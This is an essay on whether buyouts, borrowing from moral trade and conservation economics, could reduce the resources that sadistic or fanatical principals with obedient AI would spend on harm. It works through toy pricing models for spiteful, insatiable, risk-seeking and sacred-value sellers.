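# Buying resources away from sadistic and fanatical actors

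## Why anyone would consider paying destructive actors

A buyout here is a deal in which someone who wants to hurt others gives up resources, or the right to use them for harm, in return for something else. The idea is part of a debate about how people with very different values could share a world in which AI does most of the work. Most owners of AI systems would presumably want ordinary things from them, but a few might want other people to suffer, either because they enjoy it or because they follow a creed in which the victims deserve it.

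A principal is a person or group whose aims an AI system serves and whose resources it manages. A destructive principal would spend resources on seriously harming others, out of sadism, hatred or fanatical belief. Much technical work on AI safety tries to make systems do what their principals intend, and success would make the problem of destructive principals worse. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and colleagues (2026) observe that an AI aligned with Stalin "probably won't usher in utopia". They suspect that the worst futures may come more from fanatics with obedient AI than from AI that escapes control.

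### Principals and their shares

The power a fortune gives its owner has always depended on other people. A tyrant needs soldiers, jailers and clerks, who cost money and sometimes refuse orders, so a single person or small group could seldom do much harm without first capturing a state. Advanced AI could remove this dependence. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the thing valued. When a parent hires a guard to protect the children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what the parent values. Very capable AI could supply nearly all the labour while the values stayed with human owners. Each owner's AI would earn money, fight if necessary, and bring back resources for the owner to spend. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts parts of it, but it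 shows how the same share of the world's wealth could do far more for its owner, whatever that person wants.

*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gives a reason to doubt that destructive principals would fall behind over time. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence, meaning influence whose use they can decide on later. So if unaligned AI held 1% of the world's resources and humans with aligned AI held 99%, the humans should end up with roughly 99% of the influence. Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the symmetry argument behind this. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, each group should do as well as the AI.

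That symmetry also applies to owners with bad values. Suppose there are a hundred equal owners, one of them a sadist. The sadist's AI can copy any investment, settlement or defence plan that works for the other ninety-nine, so the sadist keeps about 1% of the resources and differs from the others only in how they eventually use the proceeds. Carlsmith is right that sadists are "not necessarily competitive", but they can remain a problem without gaining any advantage over other owners.

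Christiano says that the assumption "isn't really true" and lists eleven ways it could fail, though he thinks it is close enough to the truth to reason with. He notes that a group with 1% of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half. The other 99% cannot make the same threat, so a ruthless minority could end up with more than its share. On the other hand, he says, a majority need not compete with a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. The majority might choose not to, however.

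### What one per cent could do

Fanatical regimes are weak at present. Althaus and colleagues count three authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), with about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. That small share limits the damage they can do. But Althaus and colleagues warn that this may not hold in the far future, because fanatics who controlled only 1% of the accessible universe, the part that spacecraft could ever reach, could still cause astronomical suffering. The 1% figure is illustrative. Even that share would hold vastly more matter and energy than humanity has used in its whole history, and an owner with advanced AI could turn all of it to one purpose.

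The same authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish evildoers with extreme suffering forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did. Everyone counted in these figures had also chosen "forever" when asked separately how long such suffering should last, and had said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. The authors advise caution because the questions were abstract, the samples came from online panels, and many people contradicted themselves. Agreeing in a survey also takes almost no effort, whereas building a hell would use up resources that the builder could put to other uses. It would be a mistake to read these numbers as a count of future torturers, but a few determined people who owned large shares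 of resources would be enough to justify the worry.

Althaus and colleagues give several reasons why outside powers might not use force, the obvious way to stop destructive actors. Future technology or the distances of space may favour defenders so heavily that a weak power can hold off a much stronger one. North Korea already does this to some extent. Its economy is worth only about $30 billion, but its ability to inflict enormous damage on an invader has helped deter invasion. Outside powers may also lack the motive to intervene. States generally respect one another's sovereignty, usually to good effect, and their citizens seldom care enough about atrocities abroad to pay for a war. The United States entered the Second World War only in late 1941, and might have stayed out had Japan not attacked Pearl Harbor. States can even ally with a fanatical regime against a shared rival, as the Allies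 did with Stalin against Hitler.

Internal revolt looks no more promising. According to the authors, internal protest has never toppled the most totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies ended Nazi and Khmer Rouge rule, while Stalin and Mao held power until they died. AI surveillance and AI soldiers would make an uprising harder still, so if no foreign army removes such a regime, probably nobody will.

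The claim that war in space would favour the defender is the weakest part of this argument. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident of it, but does not share their confidence. If attackers had the advantage, a majority could remove a fanatical enclave more easily, though the enclave could also strike first. Even where force would work, an authority strong enough to suppress bad values everywhere could become tyrannical or halt growth and learning. Carlsmith therefore calls top-down control scary, while still thinking that the best futures need a good deal of it. Althaus and colleagues likewise deny that fanatics must lose all power whatever the consequences, since such absolutism would itself risk war.

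Suppose, then, that fighting costs too much and standing by means letting the harm go ahead. Payment is what remains to consider.

### Moral trade

People already pay each other to behave differently, sometimes for moral reasons. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, thinks that animals do not matter morally, and eats meat mainly because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and that Victoria will give 1% of her income to poverty charities, instead of the roughly $100 a year she gave before. Either can end the arrangement at any time.

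Both gain by their own standards, though neither has persuaded the other of anything. Paul's change of diet now sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor, which he thinks is well worth the small sacrifice. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views, and the definition covers cases in which only one side has a moral motive. For example, Victoria could pay a stranger to give up meat, which would be a moral gain for her and a financial one for the stranger. Buying out a sadist who also has ordinary desires would work in much the same way.

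Trade can also work between opponents. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would largely cancel out, so they instead send the $2,000 to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity that both support. The deal can work even if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each values the two opposed gifts as much as a single gift of $500 ($1,000 minus $500) to their own side. Both should still agree to the deal if they think a dollar given to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own campaign. The method works only if there is some matter on which the two are not diametrically opposed.

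A party's gain from a trade is measured against the default, which is what each party would do if nobody made or expected a deal. Ord describes each possible outcome by a pair of numbers (c₁, c₂), which are how good it is by the first party's values and by the second's. Call the default (d₁, d₂). For a free trade, c₁ must be at least d₁ and c₂ at least d₂, with at least one of them higher. The gains from trade are c₁ − d₁ for the first party and c₂ − d₂ for the second, each on that party's own scale. How they split the available gains depends on how they bargain.

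Ord defines the default more simply, as what would happen without a trade. Adding the words "or expected" accounts for people who change their behavior because they expect a trade. Suppose a man starts eating meat because he has heard that vegetarians pay people to stop. If no one pays him, he will go on eating it, at least for a while, so under Ord's definition his giving it up looks like a gain for the buyer. But he would not have started in a world without such offers, so the buyer has only paid to restore the earlier situation.

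The gains from bargaining could be very large on a cosmic scale. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) imagine one group that wants a pleasant, familiar utopia and another that wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the first took the Milky Way and the second took every other reachable galaxy, each would get nearly everything it cared about. They call views "resource-compatible" when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Fanatical views are often not resource-compatible with others. Althaus and colleagues point out that no shared arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, and that many fanatics regard compromise itself as betrayal. This rules out some bargains, perhaps most of the attractive ones, but a particular destructive principal might still want something else badly enough to sell its resources.

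### Two kinds of trust

Any such deal also needs trust. One of the two kinds Ord distinguishes is factual trust, which is confidence that the other party is doing what they promised. Victoria, for example, cannot watch Paul at every meal. Friends may take each other's word, while strangers can ask for receipts, end the deal if the other side cheats, or place money in escrow, where a third party holds it and whoever breaks the agreement loses it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make factual trust much easier to establish, because it could enable "iron-clad contracts" and reduce the cost of bargaining to almost nothing.

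Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the agreed thing without the deal. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria has bought nothing. Receipts can't settle this, and Ord says contract law seems powerless too, because the question is what Paul would have done without the deal. Paul may not know the answer himself. Ord thinks this is least difficult when the deal covers a short period and the parties are friends, or people of known moral character whose word about their own plans others can believe. Neither condition holds for a purchase from a sadist that is meant to last as long as the resources do.

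In *Counterfactual Trust*, the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman (2014) describes a neighbour who proposes to add a second storey that would block your view of the sea, then offers to drop the plan for a payment. If the neighbour really wants the extra floor, but wants it less than you want the view, a payment leaves you both better off. If the neighbour proposed the floor only to get paid, this is extortion. The offer and the sum are the same in both cases, so you cannot easily tell which one you are in. Kaufman adds that a busy market in moral goods could lead people to do worse and worse things, within the law, to gain leverage.

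Ord also sees the danger, but thinks it unlikely to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers in any area where they strongly believed that offers made things worse. That is some reassurance about trades between friends, but less when the seller may hold a share of the universe, a mistaken offer could be hard to take back, and the people who suffer for it may not be the ones who made it. The questions here are whether a deal like Victoria's with Paul could shrink a destructive actor's holdings, and whether offering it would make matters worse.

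## What a buyout buys, and what it costs

Victoria paid Paul to stop eating meat, but he kept his money and could start again whenever he liked. Someone who wants to stop a destructive principal could likewise buy a promise not to do harm. They could instead buy the resources that the harm would use up, or leave the seller as owner and buy a lasting restriction that bars using the seller's land, factories and AI systems for cruelty but allows other uses.

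Conservationists already spend money in each of these ways. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, by the economist Bård Harstad (2013), describes a contract for conduct, under which Norway pays Guyana $500 for every hectare by which deforestation falls below an agreed baseline. Guyana keeps the forest and can fell more of it next year if it accepts less money. The Nature Conservancy, an American charity, often buys land outright. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad 2012) gives an example of buying a restriction. In 1987, two American organisations bought $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt for $100,000, and in exchange Bolivia agreed to protect nearly 4 million acres of forest and grassland.

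If a deal breaks down, a seller who only made a promise still has everything needed to do the harm, while one who handed over the resources would first have to take them back. If the deal restricted the resources instead, the outcome depends on whoever enforces the restriction, which the terms of sale need to cover.

### When a price exists

A reservation price is the least a seller will accept, or the most a buyer will pay. A deal is possible when the seller's figure is below the buyer's. Harstad works this out for a forest whose owner would like to fell it, while a buyer would like it to stay standing. Call the owner's gain from felling C and the buyer's loss if the forest goes E. The buyer may also gain or lose something by owning the forest and not merely having it stand there. Call that D, which is negative if guarding the forest costs more than owning it brings in. The seller wants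 at least C, and the buyer will pay at most D + E. If the seller has a share α of the bargaining power, somewhere between 0 and 1, the price is

P = (1 − α)C + α(D + E).

Suppose felling the forest is worth 1 to the owner, preventing it is worth 10 to the buyer, ownership itself is worth nothing, and the two bargain equally well. The price is then 5.5, and both are much better off than if the forest is felled.

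They may still fail to trade. The buyer only wants the forest to stay where it is, and so has no reason to hurry as long as the owner leaves it alone. If the owner expects a sale soon, the owner will leave it alone, and then the buyer has no need to pay. But if the buyer never pays, the owner will fell the trees. Harstad shows that the only stable outcome, under some standard restrictions on strategies, is one in which both act partly at random. In each period the buyer buys with some probability and the owner fells with some probability. When D is zero and the periods are very short, the chance that the forest ends up in the buyer's hands is

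1 / (1 + α + (E/C) × α²/(1 − α)).

With the numbers above, the chance is about 15%. If the buyer valued the forest at only 2, the chance would rise to 40%. A buyer who values the forest more faces a higher price, which makes the buyer put off paying and the owner more likely to cut it down.

The result depends on the buyer being free to refuse to negotiate. If the owner could force the buyer to negotiate, they would settle at once. The result also assumes that the buyer is content with the status quo, which fits cases where a destructive owner has not yet begun to do harm. A buyer who sees ongoing harm has a strong reason to pay now. But if a sadist has invested a fortune and means to spend it on cruelty in a thousand years, we should expect delay.

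Harstad also compares buying the forest with renting the owner's restraint for one period at a time. The advantage of renting is that the owner keeps guarding the forest in order to rent it out again. The drawback is that, as long as the trees stand, every period brings a new chance that the buyer will not pay and the owner will cut them down. Villagers in the Solomon Islands had agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 of the animals. In the published version of the paper, Harstad (2016) concludes that renting beats buying only if the owner gains a lot from consuming the good and the buyer would find it costly to protect.

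Both conditions could hold for a sadist's distant star systems. A buyer might then prefer to rent, but would have to keep paying as long as the sadist, or the sadist's AI, still wanted to do harm.

### Why buy the coal?

Climate policy illustrates another weakness of paying for conduct. Suppose a coalition of countries wants to limit global warming and the rest of the world does not care. If the coalition burns less coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Mining less coal raises the price, so other countries mine more. Economists call this leakage. In most of the estimates that Harstad cites, between 5% and 25% of the coalition's cut in emissions reappears elsewhere. One long-run study put the figure as high as 130%, which would mean that the cut increased total emissions.

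Harstad proposes that the coalition buy coal deposits abroad and leave them in the ground, starting with those barely worth mining. Suppose coal sells for $50 a ton, a certain deposit costs $48 a ton to mine, and each ton burned does the coalition $20 of damage. By selling the deposit, the owner gives up $2 of profit a ton, and the coalition avoids $20 of damage a ton, so both gain at any price between $2 and $20 a ton.

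Buying these deposits also stops the leakage. Once the coalition owns all the deposits whose extraction costs are close to the market price, the other countries have only cheap ones, which they were going to mine anyway. A somewhat higher price no longer leads them to mine more, because they have no more deposits that it would make profitable. The coalition can then cut its own mining without others making up the difference. Harstad proves that when countries have made every such trade that benefits both sides, the result is as good as if all of them had cooperated on the climate from the start. Countries can trade deposits, which Harstad describes as "tangible, well defined, and possible to protect", instead of negotiating over emissions, which are hard to measure and which no world government allocates.

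Much of this carries over to destructive principals. A promise has to specify what counts as harm. A seller who has promised not to torture prisoners could look for some cruelty that the contract doesn't cover, and a very capable AI would presumably be good at finding one. The same resources would then be used to cause harm in a different way. A buyer who takes over the resources doesn't have to list every possible cruelty or watch for each one.

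The comparison works less well on price. The owner of a poor coal deposit sells cheaply because the profit is small, even though the coal is as dirty as any other. A sadist's profit is the harm itself, so the resources a sadist would sell most readily may be those that would have done the least damage. A low price can prevent a lot of harm only where the seller gets little satisfaction relative to the victims' suffering. For example, a sadist who likes to watch might care little about cruelty in a galaxy too far away to see, and so sell resources there cheaply, even though the victims would suffer just as much.

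Harstad lists several ways in which buying deposits could go wrong. Owners might search too hard for new deposits, since they could sell even those that nobody would ever have mined. They might spend too much on making extraction cheaper. A country might also sell a deposit on its own territory and then seize it back, so Harstad suggests leasing where this is a risk. The forest model has a related problem, since the owner gains nothing by making the forest more valuable to the buyer but does gain by making it more profitable to fell. Each of these problems has a counterpart when the thing for sale is the means to hurt people.

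### Ten units of harm

We have not yet considered how the seller would spend the money. A sadist might spend it on more victims, whereas a forest owner might spend it on schools or roads.

Suppose a sadist holds 10 units of resources and gets 1 point of satisfaction from each unit spent on harm. The buyer holds 990 units, has good uses for all of them, and minds each unit spent on harm as much as losing 100 units. Without a deal, the sadist spends all 10 units on harm, which is as bad for the buyer as losing 1,000 units, more than the buyer owns. The table compares four deals with that default. The last column gives the units the buyer ends up with, minus 100 for every unit spent on harm.

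| What happens | Units spent on harm | Sadist's points | Buyer's units | Buyer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 10 | 990 | −10 |
| Buyer pays 10 ordinary units for the sadist's 10 | 10 | 10 | 990 | −10 |
| Buyer pays 12 ordinary units for the sadist's 10 | 12 | 12 | 988 | −212 |
| Buyer pays 12 ordinary units for a promise not to use the original 10 for harm | 12 | 12 | 978 | −222 |
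| Buyer pays with something harmless, worth 12 points to the sadist and costing 5 units | 0 | 12 | 995 | 995 |

No payment in ordinary resources helps the buyer, even though the buyer cares about each unit of harm a hundred times as much as about a unit of wealth. The sadist won't give up 10 units for fewer than 10, and will spend any payment on harm. At best, the two swap equal amounts and the harm stays the same. If the buyer offers more to make the deal attractive, the harm grows. A promise not to use the original 10 units for harm doesn't help either, because the sadist can use the payment for harm instead. If the promise also covered the payment, a sadist who wants only harm would have no use for the payment.

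The trade in the last row works because the sadist cannot turn the payment into harm. The sadist gains 2 points. The buyer gives up something worth 5 units, receives 10, and removes a harm it counted as a loss of 1,000, for a total gain of 1,005.

Three things could spoil this result. One is that the sadist might be able to get the harmless thing elsewhere. If anyone would sell it for 5 units, the sadist would buy it without any buyout and spend the other 5 units on harm, for a total of 17 points. An offer of the same thing for all 10 units would then bring only 12 points, and the sadist would turn it down. The payment therefore has to be something that the buyer controls, or that its owners agree not to sell cheaply. (The ordinary purchase would still have cut the harm by half, so plain commerce with a sadist who has other tastes does some good by itself.)

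A payment in kind can also free up money. Suppose the buyer pays for a sadist's house in exchange for a promise, and the sadist would otherwise have paid for it himself. He can now spend the money he saved on cruelty, even though the house itself can't be used to hurt anyone. This is another reason to buy all of a seller's resources rather than a promise about some of them, since a seller with nothing left has no budget to free up.

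The price of 5 units is near the bottom of a very wide range. The sadist would accept anything worth more than 10 points, which would cost the buyer a little over 4 units at the same rate, while the buyer would give up almost everything to prevent the harm. If the buyer could supply any quantity of harmless goods at that rate, and the two bargained as equals under Harstad's formula, the price would be around 500 units, half of all the wealth in the example. That price would reflect how much the buyer minds the harm far more than how much the sadist enjoys it.

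### What the payment could be

Moorhouse and MacAskill list reasons why groups with different values might still want to trade in a technologically mature society. They had in mind ordinary moral disagreements, such as that between people who want bliss and people who want wisdom, but the list is also useful for finding offers that a destructive principal might accept.

Groups may want different kinds of resources, in different places. Some might want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their star, while others would be happy with any matter at all. A group that prizes our own solar system could give up distant galaxies to people who don't care where their galaxies are. For a fanatic, the valued place might be a holy city or an ancestral homeland. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait, and who gets most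 of them despite having only a small share of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have the money. A buyer could collect relics or sacred land in the same way and offer them to the one group that wants them above everything else. Such things meet the condition that the seller can't get them anywhere else. But people can be hurt on a planet or in a city, so the buyer would need to attach a restriction when handing one over.

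In the example, a unit was worth the same to the sadist whenever it came. If the sadist is instead impatient, and values one unit today more than ten units in a thousand years, the buyer can give one unit of ordinary resources today in exchange for all ten later units. The total harm then falls from ten units to one. But the buyer has still provided the resources for that harm, and the people who suffer it are alive now. Many buyers would refuse for those reasons, even though the total harm is lower. An impatient sadist who also likes luxuries would be a much better prospect, because the buyer could offer only luxuries today, which hurt no one.

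Attitudes to risk offer similar opportunities for a deal. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two great powers that hold 10 units each and expect one of them to win a decisive advantage. Each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or 1. If each power values every tenfold increase in its holdings equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each would give both powers fifty times that amount.

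If one of the two powers is a destructive principal, the even split is a bad deal for its victims, because the destructive power now has 5,000 units for certain instead of about 5,000 on average. But it would accept any guarantee above 100 units in place of its gamble, so a counterpart who bargained hard could cut its expected holdings by up to 98% while giving up only ordinary resources. The same essay describes a milder version for individuals, in which a cautious person gives up part of the gain in worlds where people come to own the stars in return for a guaranteed minimum in worlds where they do not. A cautious sadist might take that deal too, and would then have fewer resources in the worlds where they are most plentiful. Offers like these lapse once everyone knows the outcome.

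The last item on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list is "hybrid goods", which satisfy two views with the same resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might together build a society whose members have both. It's hard to see what the equivalent would be for cruelty and kindness, but many people with destructive creeds also want things that nobody else minds, such as temples, rituals or a community that keeps the old laws. A buyer who is indifferent to these things gives up little by offering them. A rival believer would have more trouble. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that two people who care about worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no single act of worship can serve both gods.

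### Tomasik's compromise

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, looks for hybrids in a conflict that resembles this one more closely, since one side wants to preserve what the other regards as vast suffering. He imagines two movements competing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the pain that animals suffer in them. Animal welfarists want to end that pain, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, which it values at 100, and a 50% chance of getting nothing, so fighting is worth 50 to each.

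Now suppose the ecologists care more about the variety of species than about the number of animals, and more about big, majestic animals than about termites. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. They could also add robot animals that feel nothing when a predator eats them, or simulations of wildlife without the suffering. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as total victory. Both sides then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

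On a graph with one side's satisfaction on each axis, the expected results of fighting lie on a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and the odds of winning determine where on the line the result falls. The possible compromises form a curve that bulges outward above that line. It bulges because each side can satisfy its most important wishes first and give up what it cares about least. If the two sides want exact opposites, there is no bulge and nothing to gain by trading.

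Tomasik's robots and simulations are the best candidates so far for compensation that a sadist could not use to harm anyone. A sadist who enjoys watching cruelty might accept a perfect imitation in which nobody suffers. But the imitation is worthless to a sadist who wants real suffering, and a fanatic who thinks that real sinners deserve real punishment would probably reject it too. The buyer would therefore need to know what the seller wants, which might be hard to discover and which the seller would have reason to misstate.

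Two features of the model should make a buyer cautious. The compromise leaves 40% of the suffering animals in place, which is better than an even chance of saving none but poor for a buyer who could have expected to win. Tomasik also accepts that the stronger side will get more of what it wants ("might makes right"), so a destructive principal that expects to grow will hold out for better terms, just as a company's founders may refuse to sell early. Holding out can also be a mistake. Tomasik mentions the discount-voucher company Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that two years later.

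### When every extra unit counts the same

The ecologists were easy to satisfy because their later wishes mattered less to them than their first ones. The sadist with 10 units got exactly as much from the tenth unit of harm as from the first. Economists call such preferences linear. A second sadist might also get 10 points from 10 units, but 5 from the first unit, 2 from the second and only 3 from the other eight together. A buyer could get this sadist to give up those eight units by offering something harmless worth slightly more than 3 points to them. The linear sadist would want more than 8 points to give up eight units.

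This difference becomes enormous when wealth is very large. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) analyses bargains between agents who cannot communicate but whose choices are correlated. It finds that when satisfaction grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount, the gains from trade can be vast, and reaching some bargain matters far more to each party than getting a larger share of it. A sadist whose satisfaction grew this way and who owned a billion units would be nine tenfold steps above a single unit, and giving up 90% of the fortune would take away only one of those steps.

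If both parties are linear, neither can give up resources at little loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that gains from trade are then "especially unlikely", unless the two find a good hybrid. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* shows how little even an excellent hybrid would add. Suppose two people own one galaxy each and value every galaxy's worth of their favourite thing equally. If a shared use of both galaxies gives each of them 99.999% of what is possible, each goes from one galaxy's worth to almost two, and trade between them can't more than double what each has. To gain a hundredfold, they would need a hundred partners and a single use of resources that was nearly ideal for all of them, which according to the essay will seldom exist.

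The buyer in the ten-unit example could still buy out a linear sadist, because the buyer minds harm so much. If each unit the buyer spent on harmless goods gave the sadist half a point, buying all 10 units would take just over 20, which the buyer would gladly spend. At a hundredth of a point per unit, the purchase would take everything the buyer has. Linear preferences on the seller's side remove the discount, and the price rises in proportion to the resources for sale.

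The same essay finds larger gains where many people share a minor wish. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy and would like to fill it with copies of themselves. They also care, a thousand times less, about something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Acting separately, each makes copies. If they all agree to build the civilisations instead, each gets a million times as much of something a thousand times less valuable to them, and so ends up a thousand times better off. An end to torture could be a shared wish of this kind, which would let many buyers pool their money, although each would prefer the others to pay. The essay warns that sadism could also be a shared goal. If many owners had separate private projects and a slight shared wish to see the wicked suffer, the same kind of agreement would move their resources into punishment.

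The seller's wealth also matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very wealthy people to run out of uses for comforts and luxuries, and to spend the rest of their money on desires that can never be fully satisfied. These could include generous aims, but also bigger monuments or more victims. If a general bargain took place today, they say, many people might get most of what they want from goods that soon satisfy them, but the same people would be much harder to satisfy once they were rich. A sadist with an ordinary income might sell a claim on some future galaxy for a comfortable house. A sadist who already owned the galaxy would have little use for the house, so the buyer would have to offer something else.

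Preferences with increasing returns would be worse still. Tomasik's example is someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and so would prefer a 50% chance of all the matter in the reachable universe to a guarantee of half. A sadist who felt that way about harm, and valued 10 units at 100 points, would value 5 units at only 25. The buyer would have to offer more than 75 points in compensation for the first 5 units and a little over 25 for the rest, so buying only part of the holdings would be a bad deal. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

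Destructive actors with linear preferences, who value each added unit of resources as much as the last, may not stay rare. *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that people whose satisfaction levels off will tend to trade away most of their resources to people with linear preferences, because they are less willing to give up safe resources near Earth for a larger but riskier claim further out. If so, the destructive actors who would sell cheaply will eventually sell to someone, perhaps to another sadist. A buyer who waits may find that most of the wealth destructive actors still hold belongs to people who want to use all of it for harm.

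## Which destructive actors would sell

The sadist with ten units of resources enjoyed something harmless as well as cruelty, so the buyer had something to offer. People hurt others for many other reasons, and their reasons largely determine whether they would accept anything a buyer could offer. The table lists sellers by motive, though a real person may well have several.

| Seller | Is there a price? | What might work |
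|---|---|---|
| Harms others in pursuit of wealth or power | Yes, often a low one | Money, or a harmless method that pays as well |
| Sadist who is soon satisfied | Yes, and it hardly rises with the seller's wealth | Harmless pleasures |
| Sadist who always wants more | Yes, but it rises in step with the seller's wealth | Harmless pleasures in vast amounts |
| Spiteful actor who wants the buyer to lose | Not if spite is the only motive | With mixed motives, a payment large enough to hurt the buyer |
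| Gambler whose returns increase with scale | Yes, for the whole holding | A small chance of a much larger holding |
| Believer who thinks punishment a duty | Probably not in money | A concession on something the buyer holds sacred |

### When nobody wants the harm itself

Some people do terrible harm without caring about the harm itself. A mine owner, for example, might work prisoners to death only to get the ore. This owner's reservation price, the least they would accept to stop, is the profit from the cruel method minus the profit from the best harmless one. If forced labour brings in 10 units a year and machines would bring in 8, the owner should switch for any payment above 2 units a year. The buyer can pay this owner in ordinary money, which a pure sadist would spend on more victims.

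Tomasik imagines a similar bargain over AI. A robotics company trains its robots with an algorithm that works extremely well but makes them suffer. After a long fight in the legislature, the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need for it. The robots suffer much less, and the company keeps the uses that matter most to it.

Conquerors also want things other than suffering, but paying them is riskier because they can spend the money on a larger army. An empire that mistreats its subjects would then conquer and mistreat more people. Even the mine owner might use the payment to open a second mine. A ban on cruelty therefore has to cover whatever the seller buys with the payment, as well as what the seller already owned.

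The historical record suggests that these sellers cause only a minority of deliberate mass killing. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues list the ten worst atrocities since 1800 and find fanaticism a major cause of eight. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which they blame mainly on greed, and the First World War. They attribute 69% of deaths from mass violence in the period to fanatical actors and 16% to non-fanatical ones, but acknowledge that many of their classifications are debatable. Starting in 1800 also leaves out most deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people. Including them would raise greed's share considerably.

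### Two sadists

The soon-satisfied sadist in the last section got 7 points from the first two units of harm and only 3 from the other eight. In the ten-unit example, each unit the buyer spent on harmless goods gave the seller 2.4 points. At that rate, the last eight units would cost the buyer about 1.25 units, and all ten would cost a little over 4. A buyer who minds each unit of harm as much as losing 100 units would have reason to buy all ten. If this sadist owned a thousand units, the price would hardly change, because extra victims would add almost nothing to the sadist's satisfaction. The insatiable sadist's price, by contrast, rises in proportion to the number of units owned.

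There is some reason to hope that most sadists are of the cheaper kind. Althaus and colleagues describe malevolent people as generally self-centred, whereas many fanatics will die for their cause. They also suspect that selfish desires run out sooner than moral ones, so that most people would be happy with a galaxy or two for themselves. If that holds for private cruelty too, most sadists' prices should stay low. But this is a guess, since nobody has ever met a sadist with a galaxy. (Some sellers will also pretend to be sadists in order to get paid, which is a separate problem.)

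### Spite

A purely spiteful actor gains exactly what the buyer loses, so no deal can make both better off, and at least one of them would refuse to sign. Using an intermediary would not help, because the spiteful actor objects to the buyer being better off, no matter who pays.

Spite mixed with other motives does leave room for a price. The harmless-goods deal in the ten-unit example left the sadist 2 points better off and the buyer 1,005 units better off. Suppose the sadist also loses *k* points for every unit the buyer gains. With *k* at just 0.002, the loss comes to 2.01 points and the sadist refuses. The buyer can then raise the offer, which helps twice over: the seller gets more, and the buyer's gain, which the seller resents, gets smaller. If the buyer pays *x* units, the seller is indifferent when

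2.4*x* − 10 = *k*(1,010 − *x*).

The left side is what the seller gains from the goods after giving up 10 points of cruelty. The right side is the seller's resentment of the buyer's gain. The lowest payment the seller would accept is a little over 4 units without spite, 300 when *k* is 1, and about 815 when *k* is 10. A rich buyer could still afford to pay that much, but would lose most of the benefit of the purchase.

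Althaus and colleagues speculate that hatred could lead fanatics to pursue the opposite of whatever their enemies value. Such a fanatic would find a cruelty more attractive after learning how much it upsets the buyer.

### A lottery for the gambler

The last section described a sadist whose satisfaction grows with the square of the resources spent on harm, and who therefore asks a high price for part of a holding. The same sadist might sell the whole holding for a small chance at a much larger one. Ten units are worth 100 points to this sadist and a hundred units are worth 10,000, so any chance above 1% of getting a hundred units is better than keeping ten.

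Suppose the buyer offers the sadist a 2% chance of winning. If the sadist wins, the buyer hands over 90 more units, and if the sadist loses, the buyer takes all ten of the sadist's units. The sadist's expected satisfaction doubles to 200 points, while expected harm falls from 10 units to 2. With the values used earlier, the buyer's expected total rises from −10 to 798.

A sadist who wins, however, will have ten times as many victims, in a catastrophe that the buyer funded. Many buyers would refuse for that reason alone. The sadist may also fight rather than accept losing everything, particularly if they like long odds, so the buyer would need to secure the ten units before the draw.

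### Sacred values

The believer in the table wants to punish the wicked because a creed requires it. Offering such a person money to leave sinners alone amounts to bribery. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to exchange for money or other ordinary goods. It need not be religious; *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, points out that people can also treat flags and national holidays as sacred.

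Some psychologists suspected, as an economist might, that the believer is only holding out for more. In laboratory experiments, mostly with American students, people reacted angrily when asked to trade a sacred value for money, but they often changed their position fairly easily. The psychologists concluded that the values were "pseudosacred" and that people would compromise if the price was high enough.

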